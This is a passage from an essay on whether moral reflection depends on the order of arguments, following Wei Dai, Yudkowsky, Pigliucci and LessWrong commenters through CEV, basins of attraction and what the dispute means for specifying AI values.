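Dai replied that this seemed "pretty likely to be the case for humans". He said that nobody had done the work to rule it out, and he suspected people of jumping to a comforting conclusion. "Pretty likely" is a stronger claim than the "for all we know" in his post, and he gave no new evidence for it. The lack of a proof that moral reasoning converges is a good reason to be uncertain, but it does not make a random walk likely.

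### A number in a box

One commenter argued that Dai was confusing what kind of thing morality is with how to identify the right one. On this view, morality is a specification of what to do with the world. Logic may be relevant because the specification has to yield decisions about new situations it does not explicitly mention, and physics may be relevant because the specification has to be related to the world. People can say all this without knowing which of the possible specifications is right, just as they can accurately say that a box contains a note with a number on it even if they have no way of knowing the number.

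The example shows that people can know what kind of thing something is without being able to identify it. It would be a good answer to anyone who thought that morality cannot be logical because nobody has written down its axioms. But the box in the example contains exactly one number, and Dai doubted that a person's moral intuitions pick out one specification. If the specification she ends up with depends on the order in which she hears arguments, her situation is more like a box with several numbers in it, where "the number in the box" does not refer to any of them.

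### Pigliucci's applied logic

Nine days after Dai's post, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013) largely sided with Yudkowsky in *LessWrong on morality and logic*. He agreed about the pie and about slaughtering babies, but denied that morality is "logic all the way down". Logic needs axioms, and he thought Yudkowsky had simply assumed that life and consciousness are better than paperclips. Pigliucci thought the axioms of morality come from facts about human nature, including its cultural side.

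Some of Pigliucci's readers thought he had misunderstood Yudkowsky. They said Yudkowsky was describing what "better" means, not how humans came to care about it. In their view, a machine that wanted only paperclips could work out that killing people is bad and still kill them. Pigliucci answered that this made the statement trivial. The readers were probably right about what Yudkowsky meant, but on either view somebody still has to state the axioms.

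Pigliucci argued against Dai that logic includes inductive and probabilistic reasoning, where mathematical proof does not apply. He called ethics applied logic and placed it between literary criticism and mathematics, closer to mathematics. He also thought it was a weak objection that people make moral arguments that other arguments reverse, since people also deny evolution and climate change.

The first point is correct, since the detective investigating the burglary can reason carefully without proofs. But logicians can say when an inductive inference is good, and Pigliucci gave no comparable test for moral arguments. The comparison with evolution has the same gap. Biologists can show what someone who denies evolution has got wrong, while the arguments for multiplying and dividing are both valid, and neither depends on denying a fact.

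When a reader brought up evidence that smells affect moral judgments, Pigliucci replied, "They do, but they ought not to." Dai would probably agree, but he complained that nobody yet knows how to reason in a way that prevents this.

Pigliucci was also a doubtful ally for Yudkowsky because he did not think ethics needed algorithms. He correctly noted that no program can produce all and only the truths of number theory. But the whole numbers are still definite, and morality might be too, even if no program could answer every moral question.

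The reader Ian Pollock defended algorithms, meaning step-by-step procedures for getting from a description of the world to a moral evaluation. Trying to write one exposes gaps in a theory. For example, "the greatest good for the greatest number" does not specify whether to maximize the average or the total. Pollock thought that a moral view that could not be stated as an algorithm was probably incoherent and should be refined or discarded.

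Pigliucci replied that some concepts are fuzzy by nature. He cited Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of the word "game", which covers many activities that resemble one another without sharing any single feature. Pigliucci said he understood Aristotle's idea of human flourishing perfectly well, although it was too fuzzy to program into a computer. Pollock said he could recognize flourishing when he saw it but had little idea how he did so. If Pigliucci is right, people can reason about flourishing without an exact definition, and supplying one would change the concept.

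## What the dispute means for giving values to AI

Dai's 2012 post does not mention AI, but Yudkowsky developed his metaethics because he wanted to build an AI that would do what is right. A woman whose moral views depend on which argument she heard first can change her mind years later. An AI told to act on the views she would hold after reflection has to determine what those views are, and its actions may be irreversible.

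### Spread and muddle

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity's extrapolated wishes agree on. His simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would do what he asked without helping him. CEV extends this idea to much harder questions by considering what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured together.

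Yudkowsky named two ways that extrapolating a person's wishes can go wrong. Spread is when the result is unpredictable, intractable or random, for example if you have a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow and nobody can narrow that down. Muddle is self-contradiction, for example if you wouldn't want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't.

The woman with 100 hours to give starts out muddled, because her beliefs contradict each other. Either argument removes the contradiction, but if nothing determines which one she hears first, her extrapolated wishes have spread instead, meaning they could turn out differently depending on the order.

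Under CEV, the AI acts only where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, have little spread or muddle, and meet no strong opposition. It also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky imagines that our distant future selves will probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

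If all this worked, order dependence would be more likely to make CEV useless than dangerous. But the AI would first have to notice the spread in the woman's possible answers. If it simulated her hearing the arguments in one order, it would get a single definite answer, with no sign that another order would produce a different one. Ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 orders, and twenty in more than two quintillion, so the AI could try only a sample. It could make her answer perfectly predictable by fixing the order itself, but then it would be choosing her values for her.

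### Several basins of attraction, or none

Marcello, who doubted in 2008 that even one person's values would extrapolate coherently, also asked under *The Meaning of Right* what to do if they didn't. He imagined that a person considering all the arguments might land in any of several "basins of attraction", or that there might be no basins at all. A basin of attraction is a set of starting points that all lead to the same place. The person might therefore settle on any of several moralities, or never settle on one.

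When Dai took up the question later in the same thread, Yudkowsky answered that a Friendly AI, his term for one that is reliably good for humanity, should "act where coherence exists and not act where it doesn't." Dai asked why Yudkowsky expected any coherence, since few possible computations give the same result regardless of the order of their inputs. He imagined a hostile superintelligence trying to craft an argument that would convert someone to a certain morality and make them ignore all later arguments. He asked whether it could then convert someone else to a different morality.

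Yudkowsky suggested that most people would not want to become paperclips. Dai replied that they hadn't yet heard the argument that would make them want to. He said that all moral arguments so far have come from humans, who aren't that inventive, yet there is already a Voluntary Human Extinction Movement. One small movement is weak evidence that an argument could convert nearly everyone. Yudkowsky could also say that an argument designed to stop people from listening is no more legitimate than a drug. The AI would then need a way to tell legitimate arguments from manipulation.

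Dai's other point is more troubling for CEV. He thought that even if most orders of arguments led people to the same conclusions, this agreement might have no moral significance. Human minds did not evolve to hear every possible moral argument, so people might all reach conclusions that would horrify them now. Measuring how much the conclusions vary would not reveal this problem. Dai asked whether Yudkowsky would let the AI go ahead if the shared conclusion were voluntary extinction.

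The 2004 proposal offers some protection because it also accounts for distance, Yudkowsky's term for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person's present self. A wish for extinction would presumably be very distant, so the AI would need much more agreement before acting on it. But Yudkowsky described spread, muddle and distance as ad hoc quantities he expected to replace.

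Another commenter asked whether "not act" is a meaningful option for a singleton, a single agent that controls the world. If such an agent can stop a disaster but does nothing, it has still determined what happens.

The thread also contains a proposal to weight each basin by the share of starting points and argument orders that lead to it. Suppose half the orders lead the woman to 100 hours per life and half to 3.6 seconds, which is 0.001 hours. The ordinary average is just over 50 hours. The geometric average, which treats doubling a number and halving it as equally large changes, is

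√(100 × 0.001) ≈ 0.32 hours

or about 19 minutes. Both methods weight the two basins equally, but one answer is about 160 times the other. Equal weights therefore don't settle what the AI should do, and choosing how to average is partly a moral decision.

A decade after Marcello's question, a commenter gave a more relaxed answer, based on a class of procedures that aim at CEV. One would run 1,000 digital copies of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who live together in comfort forever and discuss what the AI should do with the universe. The AI carries out a plan once a large supermajority of the copies supports it. The commenter agreed that slightly different procedures might end in different basins, but would be fairly happy with one drawn at random. In the commenter's view, CEV may have many answers, "but that doesn't mean paperclipping is as good an answer as any."

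This reply requires nearly all the end points to be good enough, though it no longer requires a single correct one. Somebody also has to decide which procedures belong to the class. A thousand copies of a cult leader presumably don't, but excluding them takes a moral judgment. Predicting that the results will be acceptable also takes a moral judgment, and whoever makes it has to rely on the same unfinished values that the procedure is supposed to improve. Those values may be good enough to reject paperclips but not to choose between multiplying and dividing.

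The commenter also assumed that people would carry out the chosen procedure honestly. If there were no basins, the copies might postpone or delegate the decision forever, and the commenter had no ready answer to that.

### Six metaethical alternatives

In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* (2014), Dai listed six positions that he found plausible:

1. There are facts about what preferences everyone should have, and most advanced civilizations discover them and come to share similar preferences.
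2. There are facts about what everyone should value, but they motivate only part of each mind, so most intelligent beings have some shared moral values and some of their own.
3. There are no such facts, but there are facts about how to turn emotions, drives and vague moral intuitions into preferences.
4. There are no facts of that kind either, but each person's reflection converges, and people can reasonably call the result their real values.
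5. Reflection diverges, depending on things like a cup of coffee or the order of arguments, and only agents that are already rational have values they can call real.
6. There are no facts about what anyone should do or value, including facts about what is rational.

Order dependence is the fifth. In the 2012 comments Dai called something like it "pretty likely", but here he gives it no more weight than the others. He thought Yudkowsky's position was closest to the third or perhaps the fourth, and Yudkowsky accepted "3-4" under Dai's terminology.

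When a reader couldn't see the difference between the third and fourth alternatives, Dai explained that on the third there are right and wrong ways to reflect, so someone could reach a stable conclusion and still have values that are wrong for her. If the fourth alternative is true, an AI can protect people while they reflect and then accept whatever they decide. If the third is true, it may need to help them reflect in the right way. If the fifth is true, waiting will not produce a single answer, and what the AI chooses to show people first may determine what they come to want.

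### Metaethics and cryptography

Dai drew a practical conclusion in *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025). As an intern in a software company's cryptography department, he had to attack a random number generator that someone in another department had invented for a product. He had no experience with that kind of code-breaking, but he quickly broke it, and the inventor switched to an established algorithm. Experiences like this teach cryptographers how easily they can become overconfident, and "don't roll your own crypto" is standard advice.

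Philosophers rarely get such a clear lesson. A critic can show that a theory has an implausible consequence, but its defender can accept the consequence and keep the theory. The woman choosing between multiplying and dividing is in the same position. Philosophers also lack an equivalent of the established algorithms the inventor could fall back on.

Dai worries that people will build a mistaken theory into an AI. In the comments he gives the example of moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. If it is true, he says, aligning AI with human values would be pointless, and the AI should find and follow the moral truths instead. If it is false, an AI designed to do that could be disastrous. "Pointless" is too strong, because human values might still be a fair guide to the moral truth. His other example is more convincing. Some designers assume that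 people can't be mistaken about their own values, perhaps without realizing that this is a metaethical position. They would see no need for an AI to help people think about their values, which could be disastrous if people can be mistaken.

One reader objected that Dai's slogan suits software engineers but not cryptographers, who have to invent new algorithms, and that LessWrong is more like a community of cryptographers. Dai pointed to his footnote, which encourages new metaethical ideas and warns only against building highly consequential systems that depend on them, so the objection applies to the slogan more than to his advice. The reader was right that someone had to invent the established algorithms too, but cryptographers have a way to test new algorithms before anyone relies on them.

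When asked what researchers should do instead, Dai first suggested designing AI so that the outcome is acceptable under every plausible metaethical position. He also suggested working on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it succeed. If neither looked feasible, he said, researchers should tell company leaders, officials and the public this, and support a pause in AI development. Another reader found it odd that Dai warned against homemade metaethics but recommended work on metaphilosophy. Dai answered that philosophers have put much less effort into metaphilosophy than into metaethics, so it is more likely to contain an overlooked idea that everyone could accept, though he didn't think this was very likely.

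In a LessWrong discussion in December 2025, Dai applied the warning to Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He said Yudkowsky had been too confident in his metaethics, citing *Morality Isn't Logical* and the list of six alternatives. He added that nobody should try to solve such problems on a deadline and put the answers into an AI, especially if most professional philosophers think the answers are wrong.

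The 2012 post supports only part of this charge. Yudkowsky had already allowed that extrapolation might be chaotic and depend on order, so at least in what he wrote, he was not overconfident about that. He was much more confident that he had explained what "right" means. The post gives a reason to doubt that explanation, since he never showed that a person's moral intuitions determine a single function.

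Another participant questioned the appeal to professional philosophers, arguing that most people in the world believe in God, so anyone who cares about the truth has to be willing to disagree with a majority. The participant added that academic philosophy might reward the wrong things and make little progress, and asked what Dai would say to someone who disregarded the whole field for that reason. But the participant also acknowledged that being sure almost everyone else is wrong is different from being sure of one's own alternative. For Dai's purposes, majority agreement matters more as a check before people act on a theory than as proof that the theory is true, and if academic philosophers are poor judges, someone else has to do the checking.

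A commenter under the November post argued that disagreement alone is not a reason for uncertainty. If two groups have opposing intuitions, it may be possible to explain where each intuition came from and find that only one deserves trust. For example, society rewards strong convictions about right and wrong, so philosophers might find it hard to believe that nothing is right or wrong independently of human attitudes. This is a fair point, but the commenter admitted that the explanation was not fully satisfying, and people would also have to agree on which explanations discredit an intuition.

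### Empowering people

An AI might avoid metaethics by giving people safety, resources and time, and leaving them to work out their own values. In October 2025 Dai argued that this may not be enough, in an unfinished essay called *Metaethics and Metaphilosophy as AI Alignment's Central Philosophical Problems*, which he posted as a comment under another writer's "Reminder: Morality is unsolved". He thinks AI researchers tend to imagine helping someone like themselves, who is unsure about her values and wants to reflect on them carefully, but he says most people aren't like that.

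Dai thinks people compete for moral status, and that this competition can push some accident of history to an extreme. His example is filial piety in China, where respect for parents grew until people held up as a model someone who cut off a piece of their own flesh to make medicinal broth for a sick parent. He says such changes feel like moral progress to the people going through them. If an AI gave people like this godlike power over themselves and the universe, the result might be as bad as a takeover by a hostile AI, because in both cases the universe would serve "essentially random values."

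Dai is now worried about people who don't reflect much at all, which is a different problem from order dependence in careful reflection. He supports his pessimism by claiming that careful, skeptical philosophy may exist only in English-speaking countries. That is hard to defend, since Indian philosophers were writing treatises on logic well over a thousand years ago. "Essentially random" also seems exaggerated, because even the filial child wanted a sick parent to get well. But Dai's concern requires only that some people's values could drift badly and that an AI would give them enough power for this to matter.

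One reader shared Dai's practical concern but not the metaethics behind it. As an anti-realist, the reader did not think that reflection necessarily has one correct end point, but was sure that there are bad ways to reflect. The reader expected things to go poorly if people simply got AIs to help them reflect, and thought that researchers would struggle to persuade the public that any particular procedure was fair. Dai replied that the phrase "As an anti-realist" was an example of the overconfidence he was complaining about. He accepted that people who think they have solved metaethics can share his concern, but feared that they would make the problem worse if their solution was wrong.

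Dai's answer concerns how sure the reader should be, but it does not show that the position is inconsistent. Someone can condemn brainwashing without believing that everyone who avoids it will reach the same conclusions. The reader still needs a list of bad ways to reflect that people with different moralities could agree on. It is unclear, for example, whether hearing only the argument for dividing is a bad way for the woman to reflect or an acceptable one.

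### Leaving metaethics to the AI

Some people expect to leave these questions to the AI itself. Suppose an AI reliably does what its user intends, and the user tells it to do whatever is ethically best. The user presumably intends "best" to include considerations they haven't thought of, and wouldn't want the meaning of "best" to change if power corrupted them. An AI that understood this would try to improve its ethics before acting. On this view, researchers need to make AI follow its user's intentions, and the main remaining danger is that a user's intentions are bad.

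Dai has long warned that AI may be worse at philosophy than at other subjects. Developers train AI with large amounts of data or with fast, easily obtained feedback, and philosophy offers little of either. An AI might therefore learn to make bad arguments convincing before it learns to recognize good ones. It might also produce more arguments and counterarguments than anyone could read, which would tempt people to accept its conclusions without checking them. Dai has since acknowledged that AI could speed up philosophy more than science, because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments.

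Even an AI excellent at philosophy might find that its user's intention didn't determine an answer. If the woman tells it to help her do what she really ought to do, it will know that she doesn't want to become a paperclip. It can show her both arguments together and avoid doing anything irreversible while she thinks. But she may have no intention about whether to give up her concern for the single stranger or her feeling about the million, and if she asks the AI which argument is better, its reply may determine her choice.
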